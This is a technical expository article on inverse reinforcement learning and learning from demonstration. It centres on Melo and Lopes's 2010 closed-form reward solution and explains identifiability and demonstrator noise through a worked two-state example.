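# Francisco Melo and Manuel Lopes on the theory of learning from demonstration

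## Two ways to learn from a demonstration

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods in robotics and machine learning in which a learner picks up a task by watching a person, a robot or another program perform it. The learner has to use a record of what the demonstrator did in particular situations to work out how to act, including in situations the record doesn't cover. Much of the interest comes from robotics, where showing a complex machine what to do is often easier than programming it by hand.

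In 2010 Francisco Melo and Manuel Lopes published two papers on the theory of learning from demonstration. In one, with Ricardo Ferreira, they worked out which goals are consistent with a demonstration that is perfect, noisy or incomplete. In the other, *Learning from Demonstration Using MDP Induced Metrics*, their method copies actions without inferring goals, using a measure of how similar two situations are.

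Both men came to the theory from work on robots. In 2007 they were colleagues at the Institute for Systems and Robotics of the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon. In a joint book chapter in 2010, Lopes still gave that affiliation, while Melo gave Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. *A unified framework for imitation-like behaviors* (2007), by Melo, Lopes and colleagues, classifies the ways an animal or a robot can come to repeat what it saw. The term "true imitation" applies only when the learner does not know the task beforehand and infers it from the demonstration. The 2010 chapter, *Abstraction Levels for Robotic Imitation*, by Lopes, Melo and colleagues, surveys robot imitation at three levels: repeating a movement, reproducing its effect on objects, and inferring the goal behind it.

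### Copying the actions or inferring the goal

The direct approach treats the demonstration as a set of labelled examples. Each situation is an input, the action the demonstrator took there is its label, and a classifier (a program that learns to assign labels from examples) predicts the action for new inputs. Neu and Szepesvári described a typical version in their 2007 paper, *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*. The learner chooses a family of decision rules and tunes it until its action probabilities come close to the demonstrated frequencies, weighting each situation by how often the demonstrator was in it.

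Direct methods are simple, and in their plain form they need no model of how the world responds to actions and no theory of what the demonstrator wants. Their main problem, according to Neu and Szepesvári, is that samples are sparse in situations the demonstrator avoids, and in a large task many situations have no samples at all. A good driver, for example, seldom drifts out of the lane, so a record of good driving contains very little about how to get back into it. Lopes and colleagues add that a classifier relies too heavily on the demonstrator, and that the behaviour it learns does not carry over to another environment.

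In the indirect approach, the learner first infers a reward function, a numerical score for behaviour, that would explain what the demonstrator did. It then plans its own behaviour to maximise that reward. Researchers call the first step inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward to a behaviour.

Learning the reward could help the learner generalise. Ramachandran and Amir argue in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) that a reward is usually the most compact and transferable description of a task. When the environment changes, the learner keeps the reward and computes a new behaviour. A learner that knows the purpose of a task may also perform it better than the demonstrator did, a possibility that Melo and colleagues wanted any account of imitation to allow for. It may also need less data, because a model of the environment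 helps it work out what to do in places the demonstrator rarely visited.

The drawback of inferring a reward is that the learner must know or estimate how the environment responds to each action. It must also solve a planning problem for many of the candidate rewards, which is slow.

Methods also differ in how much of the demonstration they use to infer the reward. Melo and colleagues describe one that takes very little computation. It treats the last state of the demonstration as the goal, awards 10 points for being there and deducts 1 point everywhere else. Two different demonstrations that end in the same state therefore yield the same reward, so Melo and colleagues class the method as emulation (reproducing a result by whatever means) and reserve the term imitation for methods that use every recorded choice.

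Some methods combine the two approaches. Neu and Szepesvári score their learner by how far its actions differ from the demonstrator's, as in classification, but they tune a reward and get the actions by planning with it. The second of the 2010 papers starts from a classifier instead and gives it some of the knowledge about the environment that a planner would have.

### A world with two states

Both approaches model a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states x, a set of actions a, transition probabilities P(y | x, a) of reaching state y after taking action a in state x, a reward r(x,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(x,a) gives the probability of each action in each state. A demonstration is a set of recorded state-action pairs.

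An MDP with two states, L and R, and two deterministic actions is enough to show how the parts work together. "Stay" leaves the learner where it is, and "go" moves it to the other state. The discount factor is 0.5. Staying in R earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0.

The value function V(x) is the best discounted total that anyone can expect starting from x. The Q-function Q(x,a) is the same total when the first action is a and every later action is the best available:

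Q(x,a) = r(x,a) + γ Σ_y P(y | x, a) V(y), and V(x) = max_a Q(x,a).

Staying in R forever earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Leaving earns nothing now, and at best the learner returns later for the same reward at a discount, so staying is best and V(R) = 2. Going from L earns nothing immediately but puts the learner in R one step later, which is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. Waiting a step in L before going halves that value to 0.5, so going at once is best and V(L) = 1.

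The advantage A(x,a) is Q(x,a) minus V(x). It is zero for a best action and negative for any other, and its size is how much value is lost by taking action a once in state x and acting optimally from then on.

| State | Action | Reward r | Q | Advantage A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | stay | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| L | go | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R | stay | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| R | go | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The learner loses three times as much from a mistake in R as from a mistake in L, because a mistake in L only loses it a step, while after a mistake in R it misses the reward of 1 and then has to travel back.

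Now suppose the record contains only one pair, staying in R. A classifier that has seen only the label "stay" will predict "stay" in L too, so a learner that starts in L will remain there and receive no reward.

Learning a reward can do better, depending on which rewards the learner considers. Ramachandran and Amir let the reward depend only on the state. Staying in R can then be optimal only if R's reward is at least as high as L's, and whenever it is strictly higher, planning correctly gives "go" in L. If rewards may also depend on the action, a reward of 1 for staying in either state explains the record equally well, and a learner that settles on that reward will stay in L. So planning does give the learner an action in L, but which action depends on the inferred reward.

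### The inverse problem and the all-zero reward

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave IRL its standard mathematical form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In the basic version the learner knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. It also knows the demonstrator's entire policy, meaning the action taken in every state, and it assumes that this policy is free of errors. The task is to find a reward function for which the policy is optimal. (They also treated the more realistic case in which the learner sees only a finite number of trajectories.)

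A reward fits if every action the demonstrator uses has advantage zero under that reward. In the two-state world, the demonstrator goes from L and stays in R. The table shows that both actions have advantage zero under the true reward, so the true reward fits.

A reward of zero everywhere also makes the demonstrator's policy optimal. V and Q are then zero everywhere, so all the advantages are zero and every action ties for best. Staying in L forever is therefore optimal too, and so is tossing a coin at each step. The all-zero reward fits any policy in any MDP, and so does any other constant reward. In the two-state world, a reward of 0.3 for every state and action gives V = 0.6 in both states, and all actions are again equally good.

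Even after constant rewards are excluded, many rewards still fit a demonstration. Neu and Szepesvári point out that multiplying a fitting reward by any positive number gives another one, and that non-trivial problems have many solutions that differ in more than scale. Ramachandran and Amir give an example with four states in which the demonstrator keeps passing through three of them. A high reward at any one of the three explains the behaviour.

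More observation does not rule out the all-zero reward either. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains why no method can be guaranteed to detect it. Someone who is indifferent to everything may act in any way, including exactly like someone who wants to be in R. A method that always recognised indifference would have to infer a zero reward from that behaviour, and it would then be wrong about the person who does want to be in R.

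A method can prefer some fitting rewards over others. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse ones. In the example, the true reward gives gaps of 0.5 and 1.5 between the better and the worse action, while the all-zero reward gives none, so this preference rules out the all-zero reward. The demonstration does not supply this preference, though. The preference also needs a cap on the size of rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every gap by ten.

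The same difficulty still arises in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), which deals with data from several demonstrators. The rewards that fit the data include one that assigns the same value to everything, and a solver may return it, depending on the objective or on how the solver breaks ties. Part of the proposed solution, similar in spirit to the suggestion of 2000, is to choose the reward that maximises the gap between the demonstrators and a baseline policy known, or assumed, to be much worse.

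### Demonstrators who make mistakes

Assuming an error-free policy causes a separate problem. Suppose the demonstrator starts in L, stays there by mistake for one step, then goes to R and stays for two. The record now contains the pair (L, stay), whose advantage under the true reward is −0.5. This one mistake makes the true reward fail the strict test, while the all-zero reward still passes.

Ramachandran and Amir replaced the strict test with a probability. They assumed that the demonstrator is trying to maximise the reward and follows a fixed policy, and that the higher an action's Q-value, the more likely the demonstrator is to choose it. With Q* for the Q-function under the best behaviour, the model is

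π(x,a) = exp(η Q*(x,a)) / Σ_b exp(η Q*(x,b)).

When the confidence parameter η is 0, the demonstrator chooses actions at random. As η grows, the demonstrator chooses better actions more often, and in the limit always chooses optimally. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(η V(x)) turns every Q into an advantage, so for a given η, the choice probabilities in each state depend only on how much worse one action is than another.

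With η = 2, the worse action in L has an advantage of −0.5, so the demonstrator chooses the better one with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. In R the worse action has an advantage of −1.5, and the probability of the better one is 1 / (1 + e^(−3)), or about 95%. The demonstrator therefore makes fewer mistakes where a mistake loses more reward. Raising η to 5 increases the two probabilities to about 92% and 99.9%.

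The hesitant demonstration no longer rules out the true reward. Under that reward, its four recorded choices have probabilities of 0.27, 0.73, 0.95 and 0.95, which multiply to about 0.18. Under the all-zero reward, each choice has probability 0.5 and the product is about 0.06. The record is therefore almost three times as likely under the true reward as under the all-zero reward, though the strict test rejected the first and accepted the second.

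Ramachandran and Amir combine this likelihood with a prior, which describes how plausible each reward is before anyone has seen the data, to get a probability for every candidate reward instead of a single answer. Ng and Russell's problem is a special case. If the policy is complete and optimal, and the prior favours rewards near zero, the most probable reward is the one Ng and Russell's algorithm returns.

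Neu and Szepesvári use the same formula, with β in place of η, but for a computational reason. Their method improves the reward in small steps, and a policy that always takes the best action changes abruptly when a different action becomes the best. The exponential rule makes this change gradual. It is part of the learner's computation, and they don't use it to model how demonstrators err.

The model is a fairly strong claim about demonstrators, since it uses one number to relate how often they make each mistake to how bad that mistake is. Ramachandran and Amir justify the exponential form by saying that it satisfies their assumptions and "is easy to reason with". They also tested it on two simulated demonstrators that were not built to follow it, in random MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states. One had stopped learning before it reached the optimal policy, and the other looked only a limited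 number of steps ahead. Their method came substantially closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and its policies had lower loss. This is good evidence that the model tolerates some misfit, though the tests included no human demonstrators.

Melo and Lopes adopted the model early, in *Affordance-based imitation learning in robots* (2007), written with Montesano, where a humanoid robot uses it to infer a task from a human's demonstration. The paper writes the model's parameter as η, which the user sets to express how close to optimal the demonstration is likely to be. This choice matters because η and the reward enter the formula only as a product. Doubling every reward in the two-state world and halving η leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no one can tell from a demonstration alone whether the person was careful and had little at stake or was careless and had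 a lot at stake.

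## The rewards that fit a perfect, noisy or missing demonstration

A demonstrator's choice in a state depends only on that state's Q-values, but each Q-value depends on rewards throughout the MDP, which makes it hard to search for rewards directly. In *Analysis of inverse reinforcement learning with perturbed demonstrations*, Melo, Lopes and Ferreira (2010) therefore first worked out which Q-functions fit a demonstration, then converted those into rewards. Their MDPs have finitely many states and actions, the learner knows the transition probabilities, and the reward may depend on the action as well as the state. If the demonstrator is noisy, the learner also needs to know the confidence parameter η.

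### Turning a Q-function into a reward

The Bellman equation, which the first section used to compute Q from a reward, also works in the other direction. Solving it for r gives the inverse Bellman equation:

r(x,a) = Q(x,a) − γ Σ_y P(y | x, a) max_b Q(y,b).

Any table of numbers can be used as Q, and the resulting reward has that table as its optimal Q-function, because the Bellman equation has exactly one solution for each reward when γ is below 1. Rewards and Q-functions therefore correspond one to one, so a learner who has found all the Q-functions that fit a demonstration has found all the rewards that fit it.

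Whether a Q-function fits depends on what "optimal policy" means. On the usual definition, an optimal policy may use any of the actions tied for best, so the all-zero reward fits every demonstration. Melo and colleagues use a stricter definition, on which the optimal policy chooses uniformly among all the best actions in a state. Under any constant reward, including the all-zero one, both actions tie in both states of the two-state world, so the optimal policy chooses each with probability 1/2. The perfect demonstrator always goes from L and always stays in R, so no constant reward fits.

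This still allows rewards close to zero, such as one millionth for staying in R and nothing for anything else. The definition also makes an assumption about demonstrators, which someone violates if they have two equally good routes to work and always drive the same one. The learner will then wrongly conclude that the other route is worse.

### What the evidence in one state fixes

The definition of the advantage gives Q(x,a) = V(x) + A(x,a), where V(x) can be any number and the largest advantage in each state is zero.

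Suppose first that the learner knows a perturbed policy, meaning the action probabilities of a demonstrator who follows the exponential noise model. Taking logarithms of that model, and then subtracting the largest logarithm in the state, gives

ln π(x,a) = η Q(x,a) − ln Σ_b exp(η Q(x,b)),

ln π(x,a) − max_b ln π(x,b) = η [Q(x,a) − max_b Q(x,b)] = η A(x,a).

The sum in the first line is the same for every action, so it cancels in the second. Dividing by η gives the advantage exactly:

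A(x,a) = (1/η) [ln π(x,a) − max_b ln π(x,b)].

V(x) has disappeared. Adding 10 to every Q-value in a state changes none of the probabilities, so no amount of watching reveals V(x).

An optimal policy is much less informative. The demonstrator's actions have zero advantage and the others have negative advantage, but the learner can't tell from the policy how negative. If the learner has no policy for a state, any Q-values fit there.

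| Evidence in state x | What it fixes | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed policy, η known | every A(x,a) | V(x) |
| Optimal policy | which A(x,a) are zero | V(x) and the size of each negative A(x,a) |
| No policy | nothing | every Q(x,a) |

These constraints apply one state at a time, so a learner can combine a noisy record in some states with a perfect one in others and gaps elsewhere. They also never conflict. Every noisy policy has some reward that fits it, provided the policy gives every action a positive probability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the same observation about a closely related model. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the demonstrator was pursuing a reward.

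### The reward formula and reward shaping

Since the largest advantage in every state is zero, max_b Q(y,b) is simply V(y). Putting V + A into the inverse Bellman equation gives the paper's closed-form solution:

r(x,a) = V(x) − γ Σ_y P(y | x, a) V(y) + A(x,a).

The evidence constrains A, and the learner may choose V freely. The two terms containing V are an instance of reward shaping, in which a designer picks a function Φ of the state and adds γΦ(y) − Φ(x) to the reward for every move from x to y. Setting Φ = −V gives these two terms. Along any path the additions cancel, except for −Φ at the starting state, so they do not change which course of action is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the set of optimal policies, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends their result. All the rewards that fit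 a given noisy policy are therefore shaped versions of one another. This is not true for a perfect policy, because the negative advantages can vary too.

Theorem 3 of the 2010 paper compares this solution set with the one that Ng and Russell had described in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. For a perfect demonstrator, Ng and Russell require that no unused action has a positive advantage. Melo and colleagues require that every unused action has a negative one. According to the theorem, Ng and Russell's set is the closure of the newer set, meaning that it adds only the rewards that one can approach as closely as one likes from inside. (The comparison takes Ng and Russell's condition over rewards that may depend on the action.)

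The strict definition rejects the all-zero reward, which Ng and Russell accept, but it still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero. Dividing the true reward of the two-state world by 10, then by 100, then by 1,000 gives rewards that all fit the strict definition, and the sequence converges to zero everywhere. More generally, the formula is linear and matches each reward to exactly one choice of V and A, so when a sequence of rewards converges, the advantages converge too, and negative advantages can converge to zero. The strict definition therefore removes only the edge of the old set. A numerical search can still end up with a reward too close to zero to be useful.

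Later papers derive formulas of the same form. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives one for perfect demonstrators in tasks of fixed length, under a weaker condition that allows unused actions to be as good as the ones the demonstrator takes. It credits the explicit form for tasks without a fixed length to a 2021 paper by Metelli and colleagues, although Melo and colleagues had already written the solution as advantages plus shaping in 2010.

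For noisy demonstrators the closest relative is a theorem by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Their demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, with a weight λ on the bonus. The rewards that fit are

r(x,a) = λ ln π(x,a) + v(x) − γ Σ_y P(y | x, a) v(y),

where v is any function of the state. With λ = 1/η this looks like the 2010 formula without the subtracted maximum, but the difference is more than notation. The demonstrator of 2010 rates each action as though it will make no mistakes afterwards. The demonstrator in Cao and colleagues takes its own future randomness, and the bonus for it, into account. If a learner applies the later formula to the noisy demonstrator of the two-state world, no choice of v returns the true reward. Choosing v to get both rewards for staying right leaves a reward of 0.13 for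 going from L and −0.13 for going from R, where the truth is 0 for both.

### Recovering the reward in the two-state world

With η = 2, the noisy demonstrator in the two-state world chooses the worse action 26.9% of the time in L and 4.7% of the time in R. A learner who knows these frequencies can compute

A(L, stay) = ½ (ln 0.269 − ln 0.731) = −0.5,

A(R, go) = ½ (ln 0.047 − ln 0.953) = −1.5,

and the more frequent action in each state has advantage zero. These are the advantages that the first section computed from the true reward. The learner now needs V, and setting V(L) = 1 and V(R) = 2 gives the true reward back. Staying in R, for example, earns 2 − 0.5 × 2 + 0 = 1, and going from R earns 2 − 0.5 × 1 − 1.5 = 0. Other choices of V fit the frequencies just as well:

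| State | Action | Advantage A | Reward if V = (1, 2) | Reward if V = (0, 0) | Reward if V = (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | stay | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| L | go | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| R | stay | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| R | go | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

With V = (0, 0), the reward equals the advantage, so good actions get zero reward and bad ones get a negative reward. With V = (2, 1), L is the more valuable state, yet the demonstrator still leaves it and never wants to come back, because leaving gives a reward of 1.5 and returning gives a reward of −1.5.

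As long as the environment stays the same, the choice of V does no harm. Shaping adds the same amount, V(x), to the value of every policy starting from x, so it does not change the differences in value between policies. Under all three rewards, staying in L forever is worth 1 less than the best policy.

The choice matters when the environment changes. Suppose "go" in L now does nothing and "stay" moves the learner to R. The learner should now press "stay" in L under the true reward. But the reward with V = (0, 0) gives −0.5 for "stay" in L and 0 for "go", so the learner keeps pressing "go" and never reaches R. An inferred reward therefore may not carry over to new environments. Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee doesn't help, because the formula has averaged the shaping terms over the old transition probabilities.

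To determine V, the learner needs information from outside the demonstration. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, this information comes from a normalisation, such as knowing the reward of one reference action in every state. Suppose the learner knows that "go" earns zero in both states. The formula then gives two equations, V(L) − 0.5 V(R) = 0 and V(R) − 0.5 V(L) − 1.5 = 0. Their only solution is V(L) = 1 and V(R) = 2, which gives the learner the true reward. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still relies on fixing a normalisation, after which each task's policy determines its reward.

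Cao and colleagues found that a learner can usually determine the reward up to a constant if it sees two demonstrators who share that reward but have different discount factors or act in sufficiently different environments. In the two-state world, two discount factors are enough.

### Why a noisy demonstrator can be more informative

A reward for the two-state world consists of four numbers. The noisy policy leaves two numbers free, V(L) and V(R). The perfect policy leaves four free, those two plus A(L, stay) and A(R, go), which the learner knows only to be negative. In general, a reward with n states and k actions has n × k entries. Cao and colleagues point out that a noisy policy gives n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so n numbers remain free.

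A perfect demonstrator never goes back to L from R, whether the loss from going back would be 0.01 or 1,000. The noisy one goes back in 4.7% of visits, and under the model only a loss of 1.5 produces that percentage. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws the same contrast. A demonstrator who always takes the best action shows which action is best but not how much better it is than the others.

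The benefit of a noisy demonstration depends heavily on the model. A learner that doesn't know η can't determine the scale of the advantages, but it can still learn their ratio, which a perfect demonstrator would never reveal.

The learner also needs the right amount of noise. If η were 10, the demonstrator would leave R about once in 3.3 million visits, so the learner would probably never see it. When η is very small, the choices are close to coin tosses, and dividing by η magnifies every sampling error. After 100 visits to R, the standard error of the estimated advantage is roughly 0.24 when η is 2 and roughly 2 when η is 0.1. The true advantage is −1.5 in both cases, so the estimate is useless when η is 0.1.

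### The estimation problems of 2007

The closed form also solves two problems that earlier authors treated as numerical searches. Neu and Szepesvári minimised the squared difference between the learner's action probabilities and the recorded frequencies, while Ramachandran and Amir used the likelihood of the record. If the reward is unrestricted and every action occurs at least once in every state, the learner can put the recorded frequencies into the formula. The resulting reward reproduces them exactly, so the squared difference is zero and no reward can do better on either measure.

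It also maximises the likelihood. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote the log-likelihood, up to a constant factor, as

Σ_x μ(x) Σ_a π̂(x,a) ln π(x,a),

where μ(x) is the share of the record spent in state x, π̂ is the recorded frequency and π is the probability under the candidate reward. In each state the inner sum is largest when π equals π̂. The same reward is therefore best by both criteria, and finding it requires no gradient steps and no repeated planning.

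Both 2007 papers restricted the reward, however. Ramachandran and Amir let it depend only on the state, to avoid overfitting. In the two-state world this makes both mistakes equally bad, since either one puts the learner in L when it could have been in R. No such reward can reproduce mistake rates of 27% and 5%. Their method also uses a prior, which can pull the answer away from the best-fitting reward. Neu and Szepesvári tuned a few reward parameters. They decided against using the recorded frequencies themselves as the solution because these are undefined in unvisited states.

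Their objection also applies to the closed form. The policy derived from its reward reproduces the recorded frequencies in visited states, and the reward can be anything in unvisited ones, so using it to choose actions adds nothing to copying. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves the corresponding result for the newer noise model, where using the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy as the reward gives the best possible fit. A restricted reward fits the record less closely, but it lets the learner apply what it saw in one state to another.

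The hesitant demonstration from the first section, with one "stay" and one "go" in L, is a small example of the overfitting. Under the true reward, this demonstration has probability 0.18. A learner that matches the frequencies can raise that probability arbitrarily close to 0.25, but only by concluding, falsely, that staying in L is as good as going.

### The experiment and the actions that never occur

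In the 2010 paper's only experiment, Melo and colleagues took an MDP with four states and five actions, drew 20 samples from a perturbed policy with η = 2, and computed a reward from them. The recovered reward had the same optimal policy as the true reward.

This does little more than check that the formula works, since it was one run on one small problem with a demonstrator that followed the model exactly. The measure of success is also lenient. When the learner estimates the policy by counting, the action with advantage zero is by construction the one that occurred most often. The recovered policy is then correct whenever the most frequent action in each of the four states is the best one, and a majority vote would pass the same test without any reward. Agreement between policies also doesn't show whether the advantages have the right sizes, which is the harder question.

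Later work on the related model suggests how hard that is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* compared recovered rewards with true ones across 100 simulated runs of a task where the learner knew the reward of a reference action. The average correlation was 0.66 with 200 trajectories and 0.73 with 1,000.

Small samples cause a further problem for the formula. If an action never occurs in a state that the learner has seen, its recorded frequency is zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the formula gives the action an infinitely bad reward only because the demonstrator didn't happen to choose it. This will happen often. In the two-state world with η = 2, a learner who watches 20 visits to R has a 38% chance of never seeing "go".

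One common remedy is to replace very small frequencies with a minimum value. For actions that a good demonstrator almost never takes, the size of the recovered penalty can then depend on the minimum the learner picks instead of the demonstration. If "go" never occurs in R, a minimum of 1% gives it an advantage of −2.3 and a minimum of 0.1% gives −3.5, while the true advantage is −1.5.

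## How much a demonstrator's mistakes limit reward recovery

A longer record reduces sampling errors, because the recorded frequencies approach the demonstrator's true probabilities. But if an assumption about the demonstrator, the reward or the environment is wrong, a learner using the 2010 formula can recover the wrong reward even with unlimited data.

### When habit outweighs reward

Under the noise model, the demonstrator takes better actions more often than worse ones. Suppose a demonstrator in the two-state world has a habit of sitting still and stays in L 60% of the time, while behaving as before in R. With η = 2 the formula gives

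A(L, go) = ½ (ln 0.4 − ln 0.6) ≈ −0.2,

and staying in L has advantage zero. Staying in L is then optimal under every reward that fits, whatever V the learner picks. A learner that starts in L and plans with one of these rewards stays there and earns nothing, when a value of 1 was available. The demonstrator, who sooner or later gets to R, does better than that.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a demonstrator can depart from the model before this happens. Their learner assumes the exponential model, while the demonstrator follows some other rule that gives every action a positive probability. The learner is guaranteed to find a reward with the right optimal policies if and only if the demonstrator's most frequent actions in each state are exactly the best ones. The mistake rates can otherwise be anything, so a demonstrator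 who leaves L 51% of the time meets the condition, as does one who leaves it 99% of the time.

The guarantee covers only the best policies. For the learner to rank all policies correctly, the demonstrator must follow the exponential model exactly, and the learner may be wrong only about η. A wrong η doesn't change the ranking because it multiplies every advantage by the same factor. The older assumption of a perfect demonstrator is less robust, since Skalse and Abate found that it allows no departure at all.

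A learner can correct for the habit if it is given the habit's strength. The habit raises the odds of staying in L from about 0.37 to 1 to 1.5 to 1, a factor of about 4. Dividing the recorded odds by that factor lets the learner recover the true advantage of −0.5. The factor has to come from another source, because the record contains only a single frequency for L, and that 60% could result from a poor action and a strong habit or from a good action alone.

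### Any reward fits some kind of irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general theorem about this difficulty. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. For every policy and every reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns that policy.

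In the two-state world, a demonstrator who moves from L to R and stays there could equally well be a competent planner who gets a reward of 1 for staying in R or someone who gets −1 for staying in R and always does the opposite of what is best for them.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the second explanation, absurd as it looks. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Reversing the sign of both takes very little extra code, so the second explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. Another simple explanation is a planner that looks only at the immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. They also argue, mostly qualitatively, that a realistic account of human biases would need a much longer program.

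Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, they show that for any policy the learner adopts, there is some reward under which it loses at least half the largest loss any policy could have under any reward. Watching the same person in more environments may not help.

These results apply to a learner that assumes nothing about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about reasonable behaviour that can't be learned from observation alone. The 2010 assumption that better actions are more likely is one. A demonstration can't confirm it, since the model can fit any noisy policy.

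In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied how much a wrong assumption about the demonstrator limits reward recovery in more ordinary cases. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward to compare against. They produced each bias by changing one part of the Bellman equation. Some simulated people planned only a few steps ahead, others were too optimistic about chance events, and others felt losses more than gains. The main tests used 20 random MDPs with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards.

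A learner that treated these people as noisy but otherwise rational could end up with worse beliefs about the reward than if it had ignored the demonstration. A learner that knew the kind of bias could often do much better, even if it was wrong about the bias's strength.

Bias often helped when the learner had the right model of the demonstrator. Chan and colleagues found that, at some strength, every kind of bias they tested let the learner infer the reward better than a perfect demonstrator did, except a distortion of gains and losses based on prospect theory. A driving simulation with four candidate rewards shows why. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, so the learner gained 0.004 units of information out of a possible 1.39. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them and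 merged normally otherwise, so the learner gained 0.70 units.

As with noise, the learner needs the right model of the demonstrator to benefit, so it can learn from the short-sighted driver only if it knows that the driver is short-sighted.

### Two models of noise

Even a demonstrator whose mistakes are random can be random in the wrong way. The maximum-entropy model of Cao and colleagues, in which the demonstrator gets a bonus for keeping its choices random, has a different reward formula from the 2010 model. For the noisy demonstrator of the two-state world, no reward satisfies both formulas. If one did, subtracting one formula from the other, with λ = 1/η, would give a function w = V − v with

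w(x) − γ Σ_y P(y | x, a) w(y) = (1/η) max_b ln π(x,b)

for every state and action. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so staying and going must lead to states with the same w. That makes w constant, and the left-hand side is then equal in L and R. But the right-hand side is −0.16 in L and −0.02 in R.

Choosing the wrong model does little practical harm here. Under every reward in the maximum-entropy set, leaving L and staying in R is still the best policy, and the two mistakes have advantages of −0.57 and −1.57 instead of −0.5 and −1.5. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses of IRL for which such errors matter differently. A wrong reward is acceptable if the goal is only to imitate and the resulting behaviour is right, but not if the goal is to learn what a person actually values.

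The damage can be much larger in the reverse case, where the demonstrator maximises entropy and the learner uses the 2010 formula. Suppose L has ten buttons that do nothing, plus "go". With η = 2, the maximum-entropy demonstrator earns an unpredictability bonus of up to 0.5 × ln 11, or about 1.2, for each step in L, which is more than the reward of 1 for staying in R. Solving the model's equations gives each idle button a probability of 9.3% and "go" a probability of 7.4%.

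The 2010 formula then makes all ten idle buttons optimal and "go" a mistake, so the learner never leaves L. The true reward hasn't changed, and "go" is still the best action for anyone who doesn't receive the bonus. A demonstrator following the 2010 model would have chosen "go" 21% of the time and each idle button 8%.

Skalse and Abate proved that learners that assume maximum entropy, too, can rank all policies correctly only if the demonstrator follows the model exactly, apart from the weight on the entropy bonus. This result applies to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, which estimates the demonstrator's policy with a classifier and then finds the reward by regression. Better classifiers and regressions reduce the estimation error, but they can't correct for a demonstrator whose noise has a different form from the one the model assumes.

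### Rewards that depend only on the state

The 2010 solution also needs a reward that may depend on the action. Many applications use simpler rewards, such as a score for being in a particular place. No such reward can reproduce the noisy demonstrator's two mistake rates, and setting the rewards of the two actions equal in each state shows by how much the requirements conflict:

- In L, 0.5 V(L) − 0.5 = V(L) − 0.5 V(R), so V(R) − V(L) = 1.
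- In R, 0.5 V(R) = V(R) − 0.5 V(L) − 1.5, so V(R) − V(L) = 3.

The difference can't be both 1 and 3. Melo and colleagues concede this limit. The true reward in the example depends on the action, so a learner that assumes a state-only reward is wrong. With estimated frequencies, however, small sampling errors would normally make the equations inconsistent even if the true reward depended only on the state.

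Cao and colleagues give the general test for the maximum-entropy model. A state-only reward exists if and only if a single function v can explain every difference between the actions' log-probabilities by where the actions lead. With n states and k actions, this gives n × (k − 1) equations in n unknowns. In the two-state world they are the same two equations as above, since the noise models differ only by an amount that is the same for every action in a state. If the equations conflict, Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares compromise that makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible. Here it sets V(R) − V(L) to 2 and leaves a gap of 0.5 between the two actions' rewards in each state, while the true gaps are 0 in L and 1 in R.

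When the restriction is correct, a single demonstrator's behavior can be enough to determine the reward up to an additive constant. Suppose the demonstrator had erred in 12% of visits to each state. Both equations would then give V(R) − V(L) = 2, and the reward for being in R would have to exceed the reward for being in L by exactly 2.

Cao and colleagues prove that with deterministic transitions this happens exactly when all states are linked. Two states are linked if there is some state from which the demonstrator can reach either of them in one step, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. In the two-state world, L and R are linked because "stay" and "go" lead to different states.

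### A changed or misjudged environment

After "stay" and "go" swapped effects in L, the reward with V set to zero everywhere kept the learner there, where its policy had a true value of 0 when 1 was available. No policy can have a value above zero under this reward, and the demonstrated best policy reaches zero under any transition probabilities and any discount factor. The reward therefore encodes the old policy, which stays optimal under it even when the actions' effects change.

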